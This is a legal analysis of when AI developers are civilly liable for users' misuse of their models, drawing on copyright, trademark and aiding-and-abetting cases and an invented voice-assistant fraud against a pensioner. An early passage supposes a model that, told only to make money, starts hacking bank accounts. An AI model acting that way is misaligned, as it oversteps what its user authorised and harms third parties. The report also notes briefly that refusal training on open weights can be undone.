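# When AI developers should answer for misuse of their models: the comparison with marketplace liability

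## The parties, the legal terms and an example

A developer is a company that trains an AI model and offers it to others. It is liable for misuse when it must compensate people whom somebody else has harmed with that model. Misuse is any use of a model to do something unlawful or harmful to another person, such as running a fraud, copying songs or writing a program that breaks into computers. Courts have had few chances to decide when AI developers are liable for misuse. In 2024, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung observed in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that there was little if any case law on the companies that develop general-purpose models. But courts have been deciding cases about other businesses whose customers did wrong for more than a century, including film companies, flea markets, makers of video recorders and auction sites. In those cases they have mostly looked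 at what the business knew, what it could control and what it intended.

The comparison already matters in practice. In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an internet provider was not liable for customers who shared songs. The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), expects the ruling to make it harder for copyright owners to win against AI companies and online shops too.

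This report covers civil liability for what users do, meaning who must compensate the victim and when. Criminal charges are a separate matter, as are regulators' powers to order safety measures in advance or fine companies that skip them. Harms without a human wrongdoer are also separate. Van der Merwe and colleagues distinguish intentional misuse from careless development, as when a computer worm escapes during a company's own tests, and from cases where a user innocently tells a model to make money and it starts hacking into bank accounts. Only intentional misuse raises the comparison with marketplaces, because it is the only one of the three in which someone other than the developer commits the wrong.

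### Victim, wrongdoer and intermediary

The three parties are a victim, a direct wrongdoer and an intermediary. The direct wrongdoer commits the unlawful act, for example by selling counterfeit jewellery or using an AI model for fraud. The intermediary is a business whose service the wrongdoer uses.

The victim usually has a good claim against the wrongdoer but may have trouble collecting on it. The wrongdoer may be anonymous, have no money, or live abroad, where a judgment is worth little. In copyright, the difficulty is more that lawsuits are expensive and there are millions of infringers who each owe little. Record companies do sue individuals, Justice Thomas wrote for the majority in *Cox*, but this "does little to stem the tide." The Supreme Court had made the same point about file-sharing software in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), which FindLaw reproduces. When many people infringe with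 one widely shared product, the only practical course may be to sue its distributor.

An intermediary is easy to find, has assets, and may be able to prevent future wrongs as well as pay for past ones. These facts don't show that it ought to pay, and a rule that sent every loss to the nearest solvent company would be hard to defend. Still, courts sometimes hold one person liable for another's conduct, even in everyday settings. *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable* (Lichtman, 2004) mentions bars that serve drinkers who then injure someone on the road, and car owners who lend their cars to drivers who crash them.

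Victims of AI misuse can find it harder than victims of marketplace fraud to identify the company whose service was used. Someone who buys a fake bracelet on an auction site knows which site it was. But when a criminal uses a model to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, let alone whose model it was.

### The legal terms

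Most of the relevant law is tort law, under which people who have been harmed can seek compensation from those responsible. In the United States, judges have made most of it case by case, and it varies by state. Copyright and trademark law are based on federal statutes, but judges have borrowed from tort law to decide when an intermediary is liable for its customers' infringements.

Secondary liability is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed, and it has two main forms. *Contributory liability* is for helping or encouraging the wrong with a guilty state of mind. In one example from the Congressional Research Service, courts imposed it on an agency that knowingly advertised infringing works. The clearest way to incur it is inducement, which means actively encouraging others to commit the wrong. *Vicarious liability* applies regardless of the defendant's state of mind.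 It falls on a business that has the right and ability to supervise the wrongdoer and profits directly from the wrong. For example, the owner of an entertainment venue can be liable when performers there play music without permission.

Two other terms come from outside secondary liability. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable person would take. Strict liability is liability for harm regardless of how much care the defendant took. Courts apply it, for example, to people who keep wild animals or store explosives in populated areas. A negligent developer is liable for its own carelessness, not for the fraudster's fraud. This difference matters little to the victim, because the same misuse caused the loss and the same company pays. It matters more to a judge, who has to decide whether the misuse was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe a modern tendency not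 to hold defendants liable for a third party's unforeseeable misuse, and they add that foreseeability is rather pliable in practice.

Legislatures sometimes add a safe harbour, a provision that protects a business from liability if it meets set conditions. The best-known American example, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, protects internet services that, among other things, have a policy of terminating customers who repeatedly infringe copyright. A business that fails the conditions loses this defence, but the failure is not itself a legal wrong, so the victim must still prove some ground of liability.

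### What the intermediary knew

The possible states of mind make a ladder, with the most blameworthy at the top.

Intent is the highest level of fault. A developer that advertised its voice model as a way past banks' security checks would meet it. Judges can also infer intent from near-certainty about the result, at least in the general law of tort. Justice Sotomayor, who agreed with the result in *Cox* but not with the majority's reasoning, gave the example of someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot someone. A court could find that the giver intended to aid the shooting, even if the giver didn't want anyone to be shot. In her account, mere indifference to what customers do is not enough.

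The next level below intent is specific knowledge, which means knowing which account, listing or person is doing wrong. How specific that knowledge must be is open to argument. For example, an internet provider that hears of illegal downloading over a coffee shop's connection can identify the connection without knowing which customer was responsible.

Wilful blindness means suspecting a wrong and deliberately avoiding confirmation of it. In trademark cases, American judges have treated a wilfully blind business as if it knew who the wrongdoer was, even though it did not. Without this rule, a company would benefit from throwing complaints away unread. A federal appeals court repeated the rule in *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), which is available in the World Intellectual Property Organization's database of judgments.

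General knowledge is knowing that some users do wrong without knowing which. eBay knew that some of the "Tiffany" jewellery on its site was probably fake, and the court held that this alone did not make it liable. Any AI developer with many users has at least this much knowledge, since fraudsters use telephones, email and banks, and presumably use AI too.

At the lowest level of knowledge, the business is unaware of the misuse, perhaps because nobody has tried that kind before. Contributory liability does not apply here, but negligence can if a reasonable developer would have foreseen the misuse. Vicarious and strict liability do not depend on how much the business knows.

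### What the intermediary could control

To act on what it knows, a business needs control, which here means the power to detect misuse, to refuse to carry it out, and to cut off the person responsible. A business may have one of these powers and lack another. eBay took down listings and suspended hundreds of thousands of sellers each year, so it could easily refuse sales and cut off sellers. Detection was harder. eBay's software searched for suspicious listings, but the company never handled the goods, and telling real silver from fake often takes an expert with the piece in hand.

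A developer's control depends on how its model reaches the user. A trained model is a set of files containing the numbers, called weights, that training produced. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) call it "an inert artifact" in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation*. Most people can do nothing with it until someone builds it into a service.

The developer may build that service itself, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Or it may let another business, the deployer, build a product that sends users' requests to the developer's computers and passes the answers back. There are many deployers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reports that Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from just over 1,000 client organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. In both arrangements the model is *hosted*, meaning that it runs on computers that the developer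 controls or can shut users out of. The remaining option is to release an *open-weight* model by publishing its weights, so that anyone can download the model and run it without the developer.

| Route to the user | Detect | Refuse | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app | Can see the account and its conversations | Can block a request, or train the model to decline it | Can close the user's account |
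| Deployer's product on a hosted model | Can see the requests, but often not who is behind them | Can block a request, or train the model to decline it | Can shut out the deployer and all its users; needs the deployer's help to remove just one |
| Downloaded weights | Sees nothing after the download | Can only train the model to decline requests before release | Cannot |

A developer that can see its users' conversations may still not notice misuse. Nobody reads millions of conversations, and where misuse is rare, even a good automatic detector may flag more honest users than people misusing the model.

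The deployer route is the hardest for lawyers to assess. Gun makers defeated a lawsuit by Mexico in 2025 partly because they sold to distributors they did not control, who then sold to the dealers that supplied the drug cartels. Justice Sotomayor saw the same pattern in Cox's sale of its service to regional internet companies with thousands of customers of their own. A deployer looks much like one of these middlemen. But a gun maker plays no part when someone fires its gun, whereas a developer that hosts its model receives every request sent through the deployer and so keeps control over the product after selling it to a middleman.

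With downloaded weights the hand comes off. Training a model to decline dangerous requests helps only so far, because, as Williams and colleagues report, other people can undo that training fairly cheaply and keep most of the model's abilities. The companies in *Grokster* were similarly placed: their users' computers exchanged files directly, with no central server, so the companies could not see who copied what. (A hosting firm that runs an open-weight model for paying customers may well have all the powers in the table. It is the original developer that lacks them.)

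### The pensioner and the voice assistant

In an invented example, a small company sells a voice assistant that makes phone calls for its customers. The assistant runs on a developer's hosted model, so the company is a deployer. A fraudster opens an account with the company and has the assistant call a pensioner and pose as her bank's security department. She transfers $50,000 to what she believes is a safe account. The police eventually find the fraudster, who has no money.

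A month before that call, a bank had written to the developer about an earlier fraud attempt and named the fraudster's account with the small company. Only the fraudster used that account, so its requests were not mixed with anyone else's. The developer still kept answering the assistant's requests. Apart from the letter, it also knew that fraud was common among its users. Because it charges by use, it earned a little from the calls that cost the pensioner her savings.

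Nothing in these facts suggests that the developer wanted the fraud. The bank's letter gave it specific knowledge of one account; without the letter, it would have had only general knowledge. The developer also had some control, since it could look for fraudulent calls and block them, or cut off the small company entirely. To remove only the fraudster, however, it had to ask the small company to act.

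In a variant of the example, the developer has published the weights, and the small company has downloaded them and runs the model on its own computers. The bank sends the same letter. The developer never receives the assistant's requests, earns nothing from them and cannot cut off the company's access to the model.

There are four views of what the developer owes the pensioner. The first, which the Supreme Court adopted for copyright in *Cox*, is that it owes her nothing unless it intended its service to be used for wrongdoing, as shown by encouraging the wrong or by offering a service with no substantial lawful use. The second, close to the trademark rule in *Tiffany v. eBay*, is that it became liable once it knew which account was committing fraud and kept serving it. The third is that it had to take reasonable precautions against a kind of misuse it knew to be common, whether or not it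 received the letter. The fourth is that a developer that can control the use of its model, and profits from that use, should bear the loss no matter how careful it was or what it knew.

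## The view that developers answer only if they intend the misuse

On this view, the pensioner can recover from the developer only if she proves that it wanted people to use its model for fraud. American copyright law came close to this position in 2026, but the idea that a seller's knowledge alone is not enough is more than a century old. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled against the Kalem Company, which had filmed *Ben Hur* without permission and sold the film for theatres to show. The justices found the case easy because Kalem had advertised the film for that purpose. They contrasted Kalem with a liquor merchant who sells with "mere indifferent supposition or knowledge" of the buyer's unlawful plans, and who does not answer for what the buyer does (quoted in Ochoa 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*).

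### From the video recorder to file sharing

The modern rule starts with *Sony v. Universal* (1984). Universal and Disney sued Sony because people used its Betamax home video recorder to copy television programmes, and the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. Justice Stevens's majority opinion borrowed a doctrine from patent law that protects sellers of "staple articles", meaning ordinary goods with many uses. It held that selling copying equipment is not contributory infringement if the equipment is merely capable of substantial noninfringing uses. The Betamax had two such uses. Some broadcasters and performers, including the major sports leagues and the children's presenter Fred Rogers, were happy for viewers to record their programmes. The majority also held that recording a programme to watch it later was lawful even when the copyright owner objected.

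That left open what to do about a product with lawful uses whose maker hopes for unlawful ones. Grokster and StreamCast gave away file-sharing software that people used mostly to copy music, though it could share lawful files too, and an appeals court ruled that *Sony* protected them. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Grokster* (2005), holding that anyone who distributes a device "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the infringements that follow. Ochoa lists the evidence that persuaded the justices. The companies had tried to attract former users of Napster, a song-swapping service that had shut down after losing in court. They had not tried to filter out infringing files. They also sold advertising, so they earned more when people used the software more.

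The justices added that the lack of filters would not have been enough to establish liability without other evidence of intent. For an AI developer, this means weak safeguards can strengthen other evidence that it intended the misuse but cannot replace that evidence.

### *Cox*

For decades the lower courts had also used a broader test. A business was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it, whether or not it wanted the infringement. Sony's music arm and other record companies relied on that test when they sued Cox.

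In 2013 and 2014, the record companies sent Cox more than 163,000 notices, each linking a subscriber's connection to illegal file sharing. Cox had a thirteen-step policy that began with warnings and ended in disconnection. Over the two years it disconnected 32 subscribers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 works, or $1 billion in all. The appeals court ordered a new trial on damages but upheld contributory liability. It reasoned that Cox had traced infringement to particular customers, expected them to continue, and kept serving them because it wanted the revenue.

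On 25 March 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, and Justice Thomas wrote for a seven-justice majority. He wrote that a provider is contributorily liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and that a copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing one of two things. Either the provider induced infringement through specific acts, such as Grokster's marketing, or the service is tailored to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial lawful use. Neither was true of Cox. It sold internet access, which SCOTUSblog quotes Thomas as saying "is used for many purposes other than copyright infringement", and its warnings and suspensions, though weak, counted as discouraging infringement.

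Earlier decisions had said that either kind of proof was sufficient, and Ochoa thinks the new part of this holding is the word *only*, which rules out any other kind. Thomas reasoned that such a change should be left to Congress. The Copyright Act does not mention liability for other people's infringements, and Congress usually says so when it wants such liability, so the Court was "loath to expand" it. Ochoa complains that the opinion discusses neither policy nor the lower-court decisions it overrode. That complaint is fair if the rule is to be applied outside copyright, because deference to Congress explains why judges should not add to a federal statute, but it does not explain why a company that knowingly serves a fraudster should owe his victim nothing.

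Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept aiding and abetting as a third basis for liability, under which near-certainty about the result can show intent. Cox lacked that certainty because it could tell from a notice which household's connection had been used, but not who had used it. The same was true of connections at universities, hospitals and military bases. On her reasoning, a provider that did know could be liable.

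She also objected that the ruling undermined the safe harbour of 1998, which protects providers from liability if they cut off repeat infringers. A provider that faces no liability has no reason to cut them off in exchange for protection, and in her words providers are now safe "regardless of what they know about their users' activity". Thomas answered that the statute had only created defences and had never made anyone liable.

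SCOTUSblog calls the disagreement between the justices narrow, and it was for Cox, which won under either view. But the same disagreement could decide a case against an AI developer, because many accounts with AI services have only one user and the developer may have a record of everything that user asked for.

### Aiding and abetting outside copyright

*Cox* concerned copyright infringement, so it does not settle the pensioner's fraud claim. A court would more likely ask whether the developer aided and abetted the fraudster. The Supreme Court has looked closely at aiding and abetting twice in recent years, and both times it ruled unanimously for the companies. It was interpreting federal statutes, so state judges hearing an ordinary fraud claim may rule differently, but it drew on general principles that those judges also use.

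*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a massacre at an Istanbul nightclub, for which the Islamic State claimed responsibility. Relatives of one of the dead sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They alleged that the companies knew the group was recruiting and raising money on their platforms, did too little to remove it, and recommended its posts to likely sympathisers. Justice Thomas, writing for the Court, said that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong. The platforms had treated the Islamic State like any other user, and their recommendation software matched people with content regardless of what it was. Nothing connected their services to this attack. The claim therefore rested on their failure to remove the group, and a failure to act seldom counts as aiding and abetting unless the law separately imposes a duty to act.

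The Court weighed knowledge and assistance together, so a defendant who gives a great deal of help to a specific crime may be liable on weaker proof of what it knew. A developer whose model writes the phishing email or speaks to the victim is much more closely involved in the crime than Twitter was in the gunman's attack.

In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), the Mexican government alleged that American gun makers kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers. Justice Kagan found this insufficient because Mexico had not identified any particular illegal sale that the makers had helped with, and had shown only that they failed to police the dealers, which is indifference rather than participation. Mexico also pointed to guns designed and named to appeal to cartel members, but Kagan replied that those guns were legal and that many law-abiding people liked them too.

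*Hikma v. Amarin*, decided on 4 June 2026, addresses what a company must do to count as encouraging misuse rather than being indifferent to it. It is a patent case about a heart drug made from fish oil, but it is relevant because Thomas had modelled the two routes in *Cox* on patent law. Hikma sold a generic version of the drug. Its label covered one use, for patients with very high levels of fat in the blood, and left out another that was still under patent. Amarin, the original maker, argued that doctors would read Hikma's statements as an invitation to prescribe the generic for the patented use as well. The justices unanimously rejected the claim. Lerner David's *Supreme Court Clarifies Induced Infringement Standard and Reinforces Skinny-Label Protection* reports that inducement requires "affirmative statements or actions", not omissions or inaction. A statement that readers merely could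 take as an instruction to infringe is not enough either.

By that standard, a developer that describes its voice model as "indistinguishable from a human caller" has not encouraged fraud, even though the description would appeal to fraudsters. Cooley's *Hikma v. Amarin* (2026) notes that the Court left room for implicit inducement, so a company presumably couldn't avoid liability by leaving the word "fraud" out of an advertisement plainly aimed at fraudsters.

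### AI companies in court since *Cox*

The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026), predicted "profound implications" for companies that make generative AI. The first rulings support this prediction, though judges have ruled against some AI companies. All of these rulings came before trial. When a company asks a judge to dismiss a case at that stage, the judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would make the company liable.

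*Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, decided on 5 May 2026, concerned the NeMo Megatron Framework, a software toolkit that NVIDIA offers other companies for training their own language models. A group of authors alleged that the toolkit came with scripts, or small programs, for downloading a dataset called The Pile and preparing it for training, and that The Pile contained pirated copies of their books. NVIDIA replied that its toolkit was as general-purpose as Cox's internet service. In its brief, NVIDIA (2026) added that inducement requires "affirmative, outward-facing promotion" of a product as a tool for infringement, and that it had only included an optional setting.

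The judge looked at the scripts, not the toolkit. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), he found it plausible that the scripts had no lawful use, which would make them a service tailored to infringement. The plaintiffs still have to prove what the scripts were for and what The Pile contained.

The outcome can depend heavily on whether a court examines the whole model or one part of what the developer supplies. A large language model clearly has substantial lawful uses, so a court that looks at the whole model will never find it tailored to misuse. But developers also sell or give away templates, presets, sample code and specialised versions of their models, and a court could judge each of these separately. A developer might not be liable for a voice model but still be liable for a "celebrity endorsement" preset that imitates a real actor. However,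 a court could divide almost any product into smaller parts until one of them looks tailored to misuse. The decision does not specify how far a court should go, and there may be no general answer.

*Disney v. MiniMax* concerned what a model produced. MiniMax runs Hailuo AI, a service that turns written prompts into images and short videos. It called the service a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and advertised it with generated clips of the studios' own superheroes. Offit Kurman reports that it also sponsored tutorials on making videos such as "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park." On 22 May 2026 the judge let the studios' claims go ahead. MiniMax had carried on after the studios sent a letter demanding that it stop, but according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), it was the advertising that made the inducement claim sufficient. The case is *Grokster*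 again with a new technology, and is about as clear as a plaintiff could hope for.

Copyright owners who can't point to such advertisements have mostly backed down. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023, partly over articles that ChatGPT reproduced for its users. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that Judge Stein let that part of the case continue in April 2025, citing "widely publicized" infringement by users. After *Cox*, the Times dropped its contributory claim against OpenAI. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026) calls this unsurprising because plaintiffs in the AI cases had typically alleged knowledge and material contribution, the test that the Supreme Court had rejected.

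The Times then tried to add a claim that Microsoft had built a computing system exclusively for OpenAI, designed for training on copyrighted work. This claim relied on the "tailored" route and concerned infringement by OpenAI, not by ChatGPT's users. Judge Stein refused to allow it in August because the newspaper had not shown good cause for changing its complaint, so the court never tested the theory. In the same ruling, described in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026), he permanently dismissed the claims over users' infringement. The rest of the lawsuit continues, and by early September all three companies had asked for a ruling without a trial, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026).

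Music publishers led by Concord took a similar course against Anthropic, whose model Claude had given users copyrighted lyrics. They dropped the secondary claims from their original lawsuit, and AI Musicpreneur, a music-industry site, reports that they later removed the vicarious claim from a newer one. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that a federal judge in California dismissed publishers' claims against Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs but allowed them to amend the complaint.

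Midjourney, an image-generation company, has asked for the most direct application of *Cox* to AI outputs. Disney and Warner Bros. sued it over pictures of their characters, and in July 2026 it moved for judgment, arguing that an online service isn't liable merely because some users exploit it to infringe. According to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026), the studios replied that their complaints are "replete with allegations" of intent and that Midjourney had ignored their separate claim of vicarious liability. Midjourney filed its answer on 25 August.

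### The case for requiring intent

The best argument for the rule is that developers cannot sell a general-purpose tool only to honest people. A model that helps a bank write to its customers can also help a fraudster write to them. If developers had to pay for the fraud, they would have to charge for that risk or offer a worse model, and honest customers would bear the cost. Stevens made this point about the Betamax when he weighed effective protection for copyright owners against others' freedom to do unrelated business. Justice Jackson said something close to it in *Hikma* when she rejected the lower court's test, writing, "Our case law leaves generic manufacturers more breathing room than that", as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Protects ‘Skinny Label’ Generic Drug Pathway* reports.

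Defenders of the rule also stress that the user chooses what to do with an output, which is often harmless until someone uses it. A fake invoice, for example, could be a prop for a training course. Randall McCarthy, a lawyer interviewed in Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, said of AI images, "It's never been the law that you're guilty of infringement before you're done painting". The argument works well for text and pictures that a person uses later. It works less well for the voice assistant, which made the call itself, so the pensioner heard the lie before the fraudster had any further choice to make.

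The free speech argument for this view is that fear of liability suppresses lawful speech. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them. The Court reasoned that a bookseller under such a law would sell only books he had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books as well. A developer that had to answer for every misuse would likewise refuse many lawful questions about medicine, security or crime. But the Court objected to the ordinance because it did not require knowledge, so the case is a good argument against strict liability but gives little support for protecting a bookseller, or a developer, who does know.

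Another argument for this view is the size of copyright damages. Copyright owners can claim statutory damages, which are fixed amounts per work that don't depend on proven loss. At the rate the jury used in *Cox*, a ten-person company whose users had copied 100 songs would owe about $10 million. Such sums can pressure even a large developer to settle. Bloomberg Law reports that Anthropic faced potential liability of more than $1 trillion before it settled with authors for $1.5 billion, in a case over books it had downloaded itself. A small firm might have to settle even a weak claim because it could not risk losing. The argument is much weaker outside copyright, where victims usually recover only what they lost, as with the $50,000 the pensioner is asking for.

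The *Concord* case provides an argument for the intent rule that is specific to AI. Before *Cox*, Anthropic had argued that the publishers couldn't show it knew of any specific infringement. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that the judge let the claim proceed because of the company's own guardrails, which analysed prompts and outputs and so, according to the publishers, alerted it to the copying. A developer that had built no such system would have had a better defence. An intent rule would remove this perverse result, because guardrails would count as evidence that the developer was trying to discourage misuse. Opponents of the rule find this argument the hardest to dismiss, but it shows only that looking for misuse shouldn't be held against a developer, not that a developer should be free to do nothing about what it finds.

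### Protection by statute

The federal government has favoured developers and other intermediaries in court and in its legislative proposals. The Solicitor General, who represents it before the Supreme Court, argued in *Cox* that liability requires culpable intent, and Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* finds that the majority followed that position closely. In the same month, the White House published a legislative framework for AI that would bar states from penalizing developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models.

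The framework is a proposal to Congress. It would change state law only if enacted, and its effect would depend heavily on the drafting. Under *Cox*, a company is still liable if it encourages the wrong or sells something with no lawful use, but a bar without exceptions would protect even that company from the states. It is also unclear whether "penalizing" covers only fines and prosecutions or also orders to compensate a victim. If it covers only fines and prosecutions, the bar would not block the pensioner's lawsuit.

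The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act has given gun makers this kind of protection since 2005. It blocks most lawsuits against makers and sellers of guns over crimes that other people commit with them, but it has several exceptions. A company loses its protection if it knowingly breaks a law on the sale or marketing of guns and the breach leads to the harm. Mexico relied on this exception, so it had to prove that the makers had aided illegal sales. Another exception covers a seller who supplies a gun to someone he knows, or should know, is likely to use it dangerously.

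Even the gun industry, which has about the strongest legal protection of any business that sells physical goods, can be liable for misuse it did not intend. A dealer who sells a pistol to a customer after the police have warned him about that customer can still be sued. Anyone who wants to give AI developers the same protection as gun makers would have to accept some version of that exception, which fits the bank's letter rather well.

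### Ignored notices

Critics of the rule object that if only encouragement counts, a company can receive repeated notices about the same customer, believe all of them, and keep taking the customer's money. Ochoa argues that the majority in *Cox* overlooked the difference between a product and a service. Sony sold recorders and had no further contact with the buyers. It knew that some of them would infringe but couldn't find out which. A service provider deals with its customers every month, so it can learn something about one of them and act on it.

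Some evidence suggests that companies have noticed their new freedom. Textbook publishers had sued Google over advertisements for counterfeit books, and Google had invoked the 1998 safe harbour. After *Cox* it dropped that defence. The publishers then lost their bid to see the notices that Google had received from others, since its compliance with the safe harbour was no longer at issue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Cox’ Pivot Moots Publishers’ Discovery Ask, Court Says* (2026). This is only one lawsuit, and nothing suggests that Google stopped handling complaints. But it is what one would expect from Sotomayor's reasoning, because once companies no longer need the safe harbour, whether they met its conditions soon stops mattering in court.

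Defenders of this view have several replies. A notice is an accusation, not a finding, and the sender may be mistaken or trying to silence a competitor. Disconnection is a harsh penalty for a household that needs the internet for work and school. Cox did send warnings, and at least one trial court has declined to protect a platform that allegedly did nothing. Other law also still applies, and Ochoa expects hosting companies to keep removing infringing files because they could otherwise face direct or vicarious liability, neither of which requires intent. If Congress wants companies to act on notices, it can pass a law that requires them to and specifies what a proper notice contains.

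These replies are strong on the facts of *Cox*, but they weaken as the notice gets more precise and the remedy milder. A bank that reports an attempted fraud has no obvious motive to invent it. A developer can suspend one user's access to a voice model without cutting off a family's internet access, and it can first check the report against its own records. The suggestion that Congress should act is reasonable in copyright, where Congress writes the rules, but weaker for fraud, because judges have made fraud law for centuries without waiting for a statute.

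### The pensioner's claim

If a court applied the majority's rule in *Cox* to fraud, the pensioner would lose. The developer didn't encourage anyone to deceive her, and its voice model has many lawful uses. The bank's letter wouldn't help her, because it proves only that the developer knew about the fraudster's account, and knowledge is not one of the two ways to prove intent.

She would have a stronger case if the developer had advertised the model as good at getting past suspicious relatives. She might also follow the plaintiffs in *Nazemian* and attack one feature instead of the whole model. Suppose the developer supplied a ready-made "bank security department" character. That could have a lawful use, since real banks ring their customers about suspicious payments. It would be much harder to defend if it urged people to move their savings to a "safe account", because real banks don't do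 that.

Under Sotomayor's approach, the letter matters, and the claim is stronger than it was in *Cox*. Only one person used the account, so the developer could not say that the culprit might have been a neighbour. The help was also far more direct than in *Taamneh*, because the developer's own computers produced the words that the pensioner heard. She would still have to show that the developer was practically certain the fraudster would try again. One letter about one failed attempt may not be enough, particularly if the developer assumed that the small company had dealt with the account. A third letter about the same account would make that assumption hard to believe.

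In the open-weight variant, she loses under both approaches. Like Sony after a recorder has been sold, the developer cannot control how its product is used. It learns of the fraud from the bank's letter but cannot stop it.

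## The view that developers answer once they know of a particular misuser

The bank's letter did not help the pensioner under the majority's rule in *Cox*. Under American trademark law, by contrast, a business that learns from such a letter who is doing wrong and keeps serving them is liable for what they do next, even if it never wanted the wrong to happen.

### The *Inwood* test

The rule comes from *Inwood Laboratories v. Ives Laboratories* (1982), in which Ives accused makers of generic drugs of inducing pharmacists to pass off the generics as Ives's product. The Supreme Court said that a supplier is liable for someone else's trademark infringement if it intentionally induces the infringement, or if it continues to supply a customer whom it "knows or has reason to know" is infringing.

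David Bernstein and four colleagues at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, writing in The Trademark Reporter (2026), trace the second part of the test to a 1946 case about rum and Coke. Coca-Cola sued a rival, alleging that bars were serving the rival's cola to people who had asked for Coca-Cola. The judge ruled against Coca-Cola, holding that a supplier need not turn away every customer who might cheat. The supplier is liable only if it knows that the customer will cheat or can reasonably be expected to cheat.

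A supplier has reason to know something when the facts it has would lead a sensible business to that conclusion. It has never been clear how much the "reason to know" standard adds to actual knowledge, because the justices in *Inwood* set out that part of the test without applying it.

Later courts extended the test from goods to services, including flea markets, as long as the operator had enough control over the means of infringement. In a 1999 case about domain names, a federal appeals court looked for "direct control and monitoring" of whatever the wrongdoer was using. A developer that hosts its model would surely meet that condition, but one that has published the weights would not.

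### *Tiffany v. eBay*

The leading decision on online marketplaces is *Tiffany (NJ) Inc. v. eBay Inc.* (2010), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. eBay carried about 100 million listings at any time and gained more than six million new ones a day. It charged a fee for each listing and took a share of each sale. One of its managers estimated that jewellery and watch listings with "Tiffany" in the title had earned the company $4.1 million in just over four years.

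Tiffany bought some of this jewellery to find out how much was fake, and judged 73.1% of its purchases in 2004 and 75.5% in 2005 to be counterfeit. The trial judge found these test purchases "methodologically flawed and of questionable value", and thought they gave only limited evidence of the share of fakes on the site at any given time. He still accepted that a significant portion of the silver jewellery was counterfeit and that eBay knew some of it might be. But he also found that sellers were offering a substantial number of genuine pieces. Tiffany had a commercial reason to want the genuine pieces removed too, because second-hand jewellery competes with new jewellery.

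eBay had not been idle. It spent as much as $20 million a year on trust and safety, and more than 200 of its employees worked only on infringement. Its software searched for suspicious listings with about 90 keywords specific to Tiffany. Brand owners could also report a listing on a standard form if they believed in good faith that it infringed their rights. eBay removed reported listings within 24 hours, and most of them within 12. It cancelled the bids, told the seller why and refunded its own fees, and it never refused to remove a listing that Tiffany had reported.

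eBay usually suspended sellers after three strikes, but it suspended them at once if selling counterfeits seemed to be "the only thing they've come to eBay to do". Tiffany wanted a stricter policy, but the judge thought eBay's was appropriate because a brand owner's report was not a finding of guilt and some sellers depended on the site for their living.

The reported listings were therefore easy to decide, and the appeal was about all the others. Tiffany argued that its letters, test purchases and thousands of reports, together with buyers' complaints, gave eBay knowledge of a substantial problem, which eBay then had to solve. The appeals court disagreed. *Inwood* covers a supplier who keeps supplying "one whom it knows" to be infringing, and the court took those words to mean a particular infringer. It also relied on a footnote in *Sony*, the video recorder case, in which the justices had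 read *Inwood* as requiring knowledge of "identified individuals". Tiffany's letters and test purchases had not identified any sellers. Where its reports and the buyers' complaints had identified them, eBay had removed the listings and suspended repeat offenders.

Tiffany had tried to avoid this requirement by telling eBay to presume that anyone offering five or more Tiffany pieces was selling fakes. The judge found no factual basis for the presumption. AI developers face the same difficulty when they infer misuse from patterns. An account that makes 300 calls a day looks suspicious, but it may belong to a dental chain confirming appointments.

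The court added that it might have ruled differently if eBay had been wilfully blind, "looking the other way" to avoid learning of particular infringements. The court found that eBay had not done this, because it had acted on the information it received.

The appeals court sent only Tiffany's false-advertising claim back to the trial judge. eBay had advertised Tiffany jewellery on its site, and it was responsible for what its advertisements said, whatever it knew about individual listings. A developer that promised customers a fraud-proof voice model could face a similar claim.

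### *Redbubble* and its aftermath

The specific-knowledge rule is less clear-cut than *Tiffany* suggests. Redbubble runs a website where users upload designs and other companies print them on T-shirts and similar goods. The owner of the clothing brand Brandy Melville sued over products bearing its trademarks, and a jury found Redbubble liable. Redbubble appealed, asking the Ninth Circuit (2023), which covers the western states, to decide what a marketplace must know to be liable.

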